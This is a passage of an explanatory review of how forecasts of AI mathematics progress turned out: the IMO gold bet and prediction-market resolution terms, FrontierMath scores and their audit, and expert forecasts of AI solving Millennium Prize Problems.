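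Christiano thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, which have no standard method. To capture that belief, he made a second forecast, which gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the same Olympiads. He decided in advance that problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, problem 3 would count instead.

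In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 but failed problem 3, which was the one that counted under the rule because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and it was the one problem that both DeepMind and OpenAI missed. Christiano was therefore narrowly right about the hardest problem, though he lost on the medal. Several AI systems got full marks at the next Olympiad, in July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of one forecaster's predictions for the year.

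Their published terms staked no money, only what Christiano called epistemic credit, meaning how much weight an observer should give each man's judgement. An observer who trusted them equally at first would multiply each man's weight by the probability he had given to what happened. Christiano had put the chance of a gold medal at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%, so the ratio after the gold medal is 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of information. Without a gold medal, it would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, roughly an eighth of a bit. It was appropriate that Christiano stood to lose much more than he could gain, because both men thought a gold medal unlikely.

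Readers thought doubling was too much for one event that neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that a smaller adjustment would be reasonable. One reader suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano also said Yudkowsky should name a higher number if he wanted more credit for a win, because a forecaster who says "at least 16%" is barely penalized if the event doesn't happen. Yudkowsky never did, so Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

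### How the Manifold price moved

A trader opened a market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, at Manifold, a site where most trading is in play money. Soon after it opened, one reader of Christiano's post sold the price down from 58% to 40%, then remarked that the position would tie up the stake for years. Even 40% was far above the estimates of the two men who made the bet. The early price may be weak evidence of forecasting skill, however, because new markets tend to have few traders and this one behaved oddly at first.

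In July 2024 DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 points at that year's IMO, one short of gold. The systems had worked under conditions far from those set for human contestants. *AI achieves silver medal standard*, a discussion of the result, points out that they needed up to three days for some problems and that people had translated the questions into a formal language. The price was around 69% shortly after the announcement and had reached 85% by early 2025, when OpenAI's new reasoning models had done well on other mathematical tests.

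It then fell to 45% by 12 July 2025, just before the contest. Traders had some good reasons to sell. In March 2025 independent graders had given leading language models less than 5% on the proof problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and Gemini 2.5, released soon after, got only about 25%. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025) says the likely cause is that developers mostly trained these models on problems with short answers that a program can check, so the models had less practice at writing rigorous proofs. AlphaProof was designed to write proofs, but it was slow and weak at combinatorics.

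All of this evidence concerned systems that outsiders could examine. The model OpenAI announced on 19 July was experimental, and the company said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, according to the statement Willison reproduced. Traders had judged the public models about right but could not test the companies' internal ones. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

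The table puts the forecasts of IMO gold together, with their Brier scores.

| Forecast | Date | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| XPT domain experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Manifold | July 2024, after the silver result | 69% | 0.10 |
| Manifold | Early 2025 | 85% | 0.02 |
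| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |

The Manifold traders had two or three more years of evidence than the people in the first four rows, so their better scores don't show better judgement. Their last price before the contest scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25.

### What the traders had actually bet on

One trader noticed that, in the spring of 2025, real-money markets put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold at about 30%, while Manifold put it at 70%. Another replied, almost correctly, that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI, one whose developers publish it for anyone to use.

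Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, on a regulated American exchange, had a "yes" price of about 30 cents. Under the terms in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, which are much narrower than the title, the contract pays only if someone wins the IMO Grand Challenge or the grand prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) before the deadline. The IMO Grand Challenge, set by a group of researchers, requires the AI's developers to make it open-source before the contest begins. The AIMO grand prize is $5 million from the trading firm XTX Markets for a publicly shared model that performs at gold-medal level. A buyer who read only the title would have expected to collect in July, but OpenAI and DeepMind had won neither because their models were private.

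Polymarket, a cryptocurrency exchange, used the same two sources. Under its contract, reproduced in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, "yes" would pay if "any AI gets a gold medal", with the Grand Challenge and AIMO named as the authorities. About $1 million changed hands among 929 traders. In the last recorded trades, "no" cost 99.9 cents, months after two companies had reported gold-medal scores. A trader who bought "yes" because they correctly foresaw those scores, but ignored the clause naming the authorities, would have lost the whole stake.

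Manifold's 70% and Kalshi's 30% needn't have conflicted. If a gold-medal score under Manifold's rules had a 70% probability, Kalshi's price was consistent with a 43% chance that such a success would also win one of the two prizes.

### Time limits, formal input and grading

In 2025, Christiano explained how he would judge the bet, which would also determine how the main Manifold market resolved. The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, the same as a student. If a company reported running times for only some of the problems, he would assume its system had divided the remaining time equally among the others. The AI could generate many candidate proofs but had to submit one, and a company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best.

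Either ordinary or formal language was acceptable. People could translate a problem into formal language for the AI, as long as the translation would not have helped a human contestant. If a problem required finding an answer before proving it, the AI had to find the answer itself. DeepMind's translations in 2024 might have been allowed, but its three-day running times would have been too long.

Christiano expected companies to grade their own proofs and said he would accept their verdict if it looked defensible, so OpenAI's result could count even though the IMO's coordinators had not graded it. OpenAI also met the time limit, working in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to the statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. The coordinators did grade DeepMind's proofs, and DeepMind announced its score the following Monday.

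The date caused more trouble than any of these conditions. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before the Olympiad in question. In early 2025 one trader argued that a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them before. Another bet 10,000 units of play money on "no", based on the opposite reading. Manifold's record of the exchange shows that Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest now mattered. He later said he would have raised his forecast from 8% to about 10% if AI companies had been given until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

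Manifold also ran a sweepstakes version of the market. When a trader asked why it had closed, the staff answered that the resolution criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstakes market. According to Manifold, they cancelled that version without declaring a winner. The play-money version resolved to "yes" after Christiano confirmed the result.

Two other Manifold markets show how much one extra condition could affect the outcome. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* had nearly the same rules on time and language, but required a reliable publication to report the result by 20 August, which the July announcements satisfied. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* resolved to "no" on 29 July, when its creator relied on MathArena, an independent evaluation in which no public model came close to gold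 on the 2025 problems. Some traders thought the same models might have won gold with better prompts. The creator offered to pay them double their lost winnings if anyone found such a prompt and it also worked on the 2026 problems.

| Market | What had to happen | Who or what decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | Gold within student time limits | Christiano or Yudkowsky | Yes |
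| Manifold, public AI | Gold by a system available before the contest | The market's creator, using MathArena | No |
| Polymarket | IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO prize won in 2025 | The organisers of the two prizes | "No" at 99.9 cents in the last trades |

### The Metaculus dates

The longest-running IMO forecast on Metaculus, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), requires the AI to be open-source as well as win gold. Users have been entering dates since March 2021. After Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark in 2022, one mathematician was surprised at how little the forecast date had shifted and wondered whether too few people were updating their forecasts. By February 2025 the median was 7 April 2026, and the middle half of the crowd's probability lay between February 2025 and March 2028.

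The median then moved later, to June 2026 by July 2025 and to August 2026 by October. Two companies had reported gold-medal scores in between, but the later date was reasonable because the 2025 contest had passed and both successful models were private. A reader who took the October date as Metaculus's forecast for any AI winning gold would have wrongly concluded that forecasters had missed the news.

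The Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) matched the July events more closely. In March 2025 its median forecast was 1 December 2025, less than five months after the announcements. But only 21 people had forecast, and the question was about publicly available large language models (LLMs), while the models that won gold had not yet been released to the public.

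## How did forecasts for the FrontierMath benchmark turn out?

Around the end of 2024, respondents to an online survey gave a median forecast of 40% for the best FrontierMath score a year later, and the actual figure was 40.7%. In mid-2025, a panel of paid experts gave a median forecast of 75% for the end of 2030, but models had already reached 94% by September 2026. The survey respondents were luckier than they appear, and repairs to the benchmark probably explain part of the panel's error.

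### What each score measured

A model answers a FrontierMath problem by submitting a short Python program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. It may run code while working on the problem, and it gets a point if its answer matches the one on file. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the problems in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and those in Tier 4 are research mathematics.

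When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024, it was still collecting problems and Tier 4 did not exist. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for the best score in its preliminary tests, with 2% on a single trial. In December OpenAI announced a new reasoning model, o3, and reported a score of about 25%. The highest score in Epoch AI's own tests of o3 was about 18.7%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems while Epoch AI used a later set of 290, and that OpenAI may also have given o3 more computing power or better supporting software.

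In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. After people had checked the flags, a corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that staff corrected 135 of the 350 problems across all four tiers and removed 12, or 42% altogether. Scores rose, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

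The rise from 40.7% to 94% reflects a better test as well as better models. If a third of the problems in version 1 were impossible to get right, no model could have scored much above 67%, and a score of 40.7% would mean solving roughly 61% of the sound problems. The flawed problems probably lowered scores by less than this, because a model may sometimes have matched the answer on file despite an error.

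Another worry is that OpenAI's access to the benchmark helped its models score higher. The company paid for FrontierMath and has all 290 of the unpublished problems in version 1 of Tiers 1–3, along with solutions to 237 of them. In the first half of 2026, Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 50% on those tiers. It solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* offers little evidence that access helped, at least for that model.

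| Date | Score | Problems | Measured or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | Early problems, before the tiers | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | About 25% (o3) | 180 early problems | OpenAI |
| 2025 | 18.7% (o3) | Tiers 1–3, version 1 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | Tiers 1–3, version 1 | Epoch AI |
| First half of 2026 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | Tiers 1–3, version 1 | Epoch AI |
| By September 2026 | 94% | Probably Tiers 1–3, version 2 | Todd |

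The last row is partly guesswork. Todd compares the 94% with forecasts about Tiers 1–3, and version 2 had replaced version 1 three months earlier.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, had also entered the Hypermind contest. One question asked respondents to predict the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025.

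Most respondents came through AI Digest's posts on X and its monthly newsletter, so they already followed AI closely. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in the field, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, 17 years earlier than the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. A few were well-known forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third on the final leaderboard.

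The survey's background notes gave respondents good reason to expect slow progress. Three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had called the problems exceptionally challenging. One of them, Terence Tao, thought that in the near term only a specialist, or someone like a graduate student working with AI and algebra software, could solve them.

The median forecast among the 353 people who answered the FrontierMath question was 40%. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, calls this median very good. The respondents were less accurate on some other benchmarks. Their median was 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test and seven points too high for a software engineering test.

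Respondents could also give an 80% credible interval. Of the 132 valid intervals for FrontierMath, 76.5% contained the result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. However, all 132 depended on a single outcome. If the best score had been 60%, many of them might have missed it, even though the respondents would have been just as careful. The survey's seven numerical questions together are a slightly better test. The share of intervals containing the result ranged from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for software engineering, and was about 77% overall, which suggests mild overconfidence.

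### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, so some people answered when the best score was 2% and others when it was about 24%. (The organisers used 24% because they had adjusted OpenAI's figure for the cost of running the model.)

The two published accounts of the earlier forecasts seem to disagree. Epoch AI says the median forecast before o3 was around 30% below the final result, which would make it about 28% if the gap is proportional. But Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the earlier median. Both accounts can be right if Epoch AI meant 30 percentage points, which would put the median at roughly 11%. Epoch AI also says the median after o3 was around 10% too high, which would be about 51% if it again meant percentage points.

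The combined median of 40% fell between the forecasts of two groups, one about 30 points too low and the other about 10 points too high. If the survey had closed in mid-December, its forecast would have been around 11%, almost as far off as the Hypermind crowd's on MATH, while opening it in January would have produced a forecast of around 51%. Combining forecasts often helps because errors cancel out, but here how well they cancelled depended on how many people happened to answer before OpenAI's announcement.

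About half of the overshoot among people who answered after o3 could come from a change of evaluator. The notes gave them a starting score of 24%, but the organisers settled the question with Epoch AI's measurements, in which o3 had scored 18.7%.

The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey had himself overestimated progress. In May 2025 he expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and he later wrote that even 75% had not been an unreasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of the graduate-level problems might score close to 75%. He gave two reasons for his mistake. The difficulty levels did not neatly separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He had also read too much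 into o3's sudden jump.

The audit, which came after he wrote this, suggests another reason. If faulty problems were lowering scores, models at the end of 2025 may have been solving nearer 60% of the sound ones. His forecast would then have been fairly accurate about the models' ability, though wrong about the published score. The survey's 40% would also have been accurate partly because of the faulty problems, which no respondent seems to have foreseen.

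Epoch AI found that by October 2025 models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once, although the best score by one model in a single run was 40.7% at the end of the year. A question about how many problems AI had ever solved would have had a much higher answer than one about the best score.

On Metaculus, 293 forecasters considered a higher threshold in *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved to "no". One participant thought "yes" was less likely because probably 10% of the problems contained errors. The audit later found errors in four times as many. If a third of the problems really were impossible to answer correctly, no model could have reached 85% on version 1, however good it was at mathematics.

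### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is meant to follow the same people's forecasts over several years. It began in June 2025, with roughly monthly surveys of five or six questions each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, in which 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public took part.

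The experts are a broader group than the machine-learning authors in AI Impacts' surveys. The panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The organisers chose people policymakers were likely to consult, including highly cited researchers and staff at the leading AI companies. They did not choose any of the four groups for knowledge of mathematics.

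Experts earn about $167 per survey and superforecasters about half that, with extra prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90 minutes, compared with about 16 minutes for AI Impacts' much longer questionnaire in 2023. Panel members see the resolution criteria before they answer and write down their reasons.

People at the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who answered the first round. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. The organisers corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, and the main results barely changed. The four kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts, so a different mix would probably not have made the panel's FrontierMath forecast accurate.

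The first round included a question on the highest FrontierMath score any AI model would reach by the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Panel members gave a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile for each date. The best score at the time was 19%. For 2030, the median expert expected 75% and the median member of the public 50%. About 23% of the experts expected models to saturate the benchmark by then, which the organisers defined as scoring at least 90%. A quarter of the experts expected 60% or less.

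Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts across the panel's questions, though they usually expected slightly less progress. Todd, a panel member who forecast 32% for the end of 2026, says he was more optimistic than most. If so, the typical panel member's forecast was too low even for the first 18 months, because the best score had passed 32% by the end of 2025.

GPT-5.4 Pro reached the public's figure for 2030 in the first half of 2026. It did so on version 1 of the problems, so the corrections did not affect that result. The 94% reported by September was well above the experts' median. Since the question is about the highest score reached by each date, the answer for 2030 cannot fall. If the organisers accept scores on version 2, the experts' median will be at least 19 points too low and the public's at least 44.

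### Tier 4 and the end of the scale

Progress on the research-level problems was even more abrupt. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems (13%) in one run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that only nine problems had ever been solved by any model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on version 2, which would correspond to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Artificial Analysis dates the model's release to 3 September 2026. OpenAI's announcement also gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8%, so high scores were not limited to one model. Epoch AI had corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven for version 2, so these scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

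AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026. FrontierMath scores can't go above 100%, so they can't do much to distinguish forecasters who expected fast progress that year from those who expected extremely fast progress. Someone who forecast 95% for the end of the year will look very accurate, even if they never imagined that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by then.

### Why one forecast was accurate and the other was not

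The difference in time horizon explains much of the contrast. The AI Digest median implied a rise of 16 points in a year, starting from o3's 24%. If the best score had kept rising at that rate after 2025, it would have reached 75% in early 2028 and 94% in 2029. That rate was far too slow, so the forecasters who were so accurate about 2025 would have badly underestimated 2026 if they had extended their own forecast. LEAP's experts expected an even slower rise, about 10 points a year from mid-2025 to the end of 2030.

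The corrections to the benchmark make little difference. Even if models were already solving 61% of the sound problems at the end of 2025, they gained another 33 points in about nine months, roughly twice what the AI Digest median had implied for a whole year.

AI Digest's survey offers little evidence that its respondents did better because they took rapid AI progress more seriously. Half of them expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030, whereas LEAP's average expert gave only a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by that year. But although the respondents who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath, they scored slightly worse than the others over the survey's five benchmarks, by a margin that could easily be chance. One year may also be too short to test who was right about later progress. Those who forecast 70% for the end of 2025 scored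 badly, but they had a better idea of where the benchmark was heading than those who forecast 40% and expected steady progress after that.

The experts' 75% happens to equal the share of problems at undergraduate or graduate level. Someone who expected AI to master advanced coursework by 2030 but make little progress on research would forecast roughly that figure. The Epoch AI analyst had used the same division to argue that 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, which proved too early. Both forecasts relied on a boundary between coursework and research that models crossed within months in 2026.

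## Who expected AI to solve famous open problems, and how far apart were they?

In late summer 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030. OpenAI's agents had a proof a year later. The experts disagreed widely, and public predictions were even further apart. The head of Google DeepMind had said a solution was at most a year and a half away, while the president of the institute that offers the prizes thought AI was nowhere near contributing anything serious to the problems.

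### What the panel expected

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. OpenAI and DeepMind had announced their IMO gold-medal scores a few weeks earlier. The table compares the experts' probabilities for each deadline with those of one superforecaster, Dan Mayland.

| Forecast | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
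|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of experts | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Upper quartile of experts | 20% | 50% | 81% |
| Top tenth of experts, at least | 44.5% | 65% | 95% |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

At the other extreme, the bottom tenth of experts gave a 10% chance or less that it would happen by 2040. A 95% forecast is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1 in favor, and a 10% forecast to 9 to 1 against.

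The differences between groups were tiny by comparison. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, and the public's answers were similar. On FrontierMath, the median expert's forecast was 25 percentage points above the public's median. Knowing about AI evidently influenced people's forecasts of how fast test scores would rise, but it didn't lead them to agree on whether AI could solve a problem nobody had solved.

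None of these forecasts has resolved, because the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which happens at least two years after publication. But panel members also gave reasons for their forecasts, and most of those reasons can be checked against the events of 2026.

### Hassabis and Bridson

Many panel members with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and that it would take a year or a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Panel members with low forecasts mostly either didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk.

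Hassabis's deadline passed in July 2026. As of late August, according to Brown University (2026), the AI method of Javier Gómez-Serrano, a Brown mathematician who works with DeepMind, had found the infinite values he sought only in related equations. OpenAI solved the problem less than two weeks later. Hassabis had therefore picked the right problem, but his date was about two months too early and he was wrong about who would solve it. A small group of traders on Manifold had doubted DeepMind's team in particular. In March 2026, their market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* stood at 13%.

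The method may also have been different. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that the DeepMind project perhaps used more traditional machine learning, not language models. If so, panel members who raised their forecasts because of Hassabis's statement became more accurate partly by luck, since it was about a different kind of AI from the one that succeeded.

By contrast, Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said in MIT Technology Review's *What's next for AI and math* (June 2025) that AI was "very far away" from being able to say anything serious about the Millennium problems. He was not surprised that machines did well at the Olympiad. Training camps teach large numbers of teenagers to solve Olympiad problems, so he saw no reason why people couldn't train a machine to do it, but there is no such training for unsolved problems.

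Sergei Gukov, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, told the magazine that the gap was one of length. A school problem might take 10 to 40 steps, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might take a million lines of computer code. No machine could search every possible sequence of that length, so Gukov's group was already having an AI system combine many steps into one long move. The proof came soon afterward, in November 2026, and at 17 million lines it was longer than he had guessed.

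### Checkable answers and benchmark scores

Panel members with high forecasts often pointed out that mathematics is verifiable, and this argument has held up best. Because a computer can check proofs, an AI system can try an enormous number of approaches without anyone having to review the failures. AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the developer behind the proof checker Lean woke up to find the proof already checked.

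Proof checking also weakens a more technical doubt. A panel member argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs problems with a way to score each attempt, and that nobody had managed this beyond the level of human experts. A proof checker can score an attempt at a theorem that no human has proved. But it does not distinguish a promising failure from a hopeless one, so the doubt was reasonable in 2025.

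The argument about benchmarks is harder to judge. Optimists expected the gains at the Olympiad and on FrontierMath to continue. Doubters replied that models still solved less than 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4, and one mathematician contrasted spending an afternoon on a problem that known techniques can solve with spending a career on one that may never be solved. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a Tier 4 score of 97.6% and the Navier–Stokes proof within days of each other. The timing favours the optimists, but it doesn't show that a model with that score could produce such a proof. The proof came from an internal model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable" than the one that scored 97.6%, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

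Todd was optimistic about benchmarks but did not foresee the discovery. He forecast higher FrontierMath scores than most of the panel, yet gave only a 7% chance to a Millennium solution by December 2027, lower than the median expert's forecast. He had thought there might be a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

### Did the problems need new ideas?

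Many doubters thought famous problems stay open because existing techniques fail, so solving one requires new concepts. One specialist on the panel said AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. Others thought language models match patterns and would never be creative enough without an entirely new architecture.

People had already supplied at least one important idea for Navier–Stokes. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw a way to break the equations using a part of them that others often overlooked. Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this approach about a year before the solution, using Anthropic's language models to work through the possibilities. On 15 August 2026 they proved that the Euler equations, which leave out friction, can produce infinite values. Gómez-Serrano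 had called this the natural path to Navier–Stokes in Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations*.

They also had a solution to part of the Navier–Stokes problem, which Fortune (2026) describes as strikingly similar to OpenAI's. OpenAI denies having seen their unpublished work, Live Science reported that September. Either way, the doubters seem to have been right that the problem needed a fresh idea, but they wrongly assumed that AI would have to come up with it alone.

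The same issue had already come up in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson (2026) noted that mathematicians had mostly tried to prove the conjecture, and that few people who study such problems know enough algebraic number theory to find the counterexample. He asked whether AI was only picking "medium-hanging fruits" that people had missed for accidental reasons, and stressed that he meant AI as it stood then. That description would have been hard to apply to Navier–Stokes four months later, because many strong mathematicians had tried to solve it.

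The Riemann hypothesis should eventually be a better test, because Litt had expected its proof to require objects and theories that did not yet exist. The Lean check can't show whether Claude and Alpöge invented any.

The doubts about architecture held up less well. The optimists had said that somewhat better language models would be enough if they had tools such as Lean and worked with people, and Buckmaster and Alpöge used roughly this approach. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that progress required the new kinds of system the doubters had in mind, though OpenAI's model was internal and outsiders can't rule out an important change in its design.

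### One solution in 25 years

Forecasters who gave low estimates also relied on a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 25 years since the Clay Institute announced the prizes. Optimists mostly ignored this record or said that AI had made it less relevant.

For 2027 and 2030, the median expert's forecast was about what one would get by assuming that mathematicians would keep up their old pace and that AI would help with whatever they solved. If solutions arrive at random, on average once every 25 years, whoever finds them, the chance of at least one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/25). Counting from September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%, so only the 2040 forecast leaves much room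 for AI to speed things up.

Mayland thought even a rate of one solution in 25 years was too high, because he put the problems' average age at about a century. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years would give the remaining six about a 4% chance of producing another by the end of 2030. But this calculation understates the rate by including the years before 2000. The Clay Institute chose problems that were still open then, so those years could not have contained a solution.

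Neither rate fit what happened in 2026, when AI solved Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis within three months of each other. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of two in a given three months is about 1 in 20,000. The forecasters disagreed about whether the process that produced past solutions would stay the same, and a base rate is useful only while it does.

### How Mayland reached 40%

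Mayland is a professional superforecaster who also helped write the LEAP paper. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains how he arrived at 2%, 40% and 80%. He started with the definitions and saw that, because of the Clay Institute's waiting period, a solution would have to appear before the end of 2025 to count by 2027. He thought there was almost no chance of that, so his 2% mostly reflects the waiting period rather than his view of AI's mathematical ability.

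He was less sure about benchmarks. FrontierMath's Tier 4 seemed a little closer to the Millennium problems than the Olympiad did, but he said he didn't know how relevant any of them were. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. The problems looked extremely difficult to him, but that might not be a good guide to their difficulty for a machine.

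Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland's forecast most. Mayland couldn't judge the mathematics, so he asked whether Hassabis was a serious person whose opinion deserved weight, and decided that he was. He also thought there was a good chance that AI would be powerful enough in general to solve such problems by 2040.

Finally he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. Either he had underestimated how fast AI would improve, or he had believed too much of the hype. He thought the first more likely, since DeepMind was already using AI on the problem and the AI was "not going to get worse". That argument didn't depend on DeepMind, so it still held when another company solved the problem first.

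His 40% forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's median, and the gap surprised him. He suspected that some panel members had never seen Hassabis's statement and that others had lowered their forecasts because of the Clay Institute's rules. If the institute accepts a qualifying solution by the end of 2030, his Brier score will be 0.36, compared with 0.64 for the median expert and 0.81 for an expert who said 10%.

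### Other predictions, from two years to thirty

A straight line between the LEAP experts' medians for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% in about 2037, and one between Mayland's reaches it in about 2032. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey had a median of about 2054, but its question was about AI solving a problem without more human input, which is harder than helping to solve one.

Metaculus forecasters fell in between. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. Forecasters put the chance of a date before 2030 at 26.5% and of one after January 2070 at 7.3%. The AI has to work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof, so part of the wait was for peer review, though even slow review would not account for nine years.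 Only 17 people had forecast, too few for the median to represent the site's users.

Mathematicians who made predictions around FrontierMath's launch mostly discussed research in general. The Fields medalist Richard Borcherds told Epoch AI that AI would probably overtake people at research in about ten years. He distrusted claims that machines lack some necessary understanding, because strong chess players had told him the same thing decades earlier. Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, and said full automation within a decade might take something like a Manhattan project. By June 2026, the mathematicians who spoke to Live Science mostly found the pace of progress frightening, though some still doubted how much AI could do in the short term.

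Hardly anyone had publicly predicted events on the scale of those in 2026. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who did, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd gives no probability for Schmidt's forecast, so it can't be scored like a panel member's, but Schmidt was clearly closer than Marcus.

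Even a forecaster who understood the technology perfectly would have had trouble predicting exactly when AI would solve Navier–Stokes. According to Axios, OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The company then spent millions of dollars on the problems it thought were still unsolved. Without the rumours, the same model might have solved Navier–Stokes some months later, or another company might have solved it first.

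### Daniel Litt's bet

Litt's predictions are unusually well documented because he made a bet and kept explaining in public how his views were changing. In March 2025 he was mocking exaggerated claims about AI on social media when Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposed a wager. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Besiroglu put up $250 and Litt $750, so Litt would break even on average if Besiroglu had a 25% chance of winning.

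The subject was research papers, not prize problems. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms for Manifold traders:

- By March 2030, AI must be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, was publishing in 2025.
- It must do the research autonomously, with no detailed mathematical guidance.
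- It may use at most $100,000 of computing per paper, a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write one.
- Litt decides who wins.

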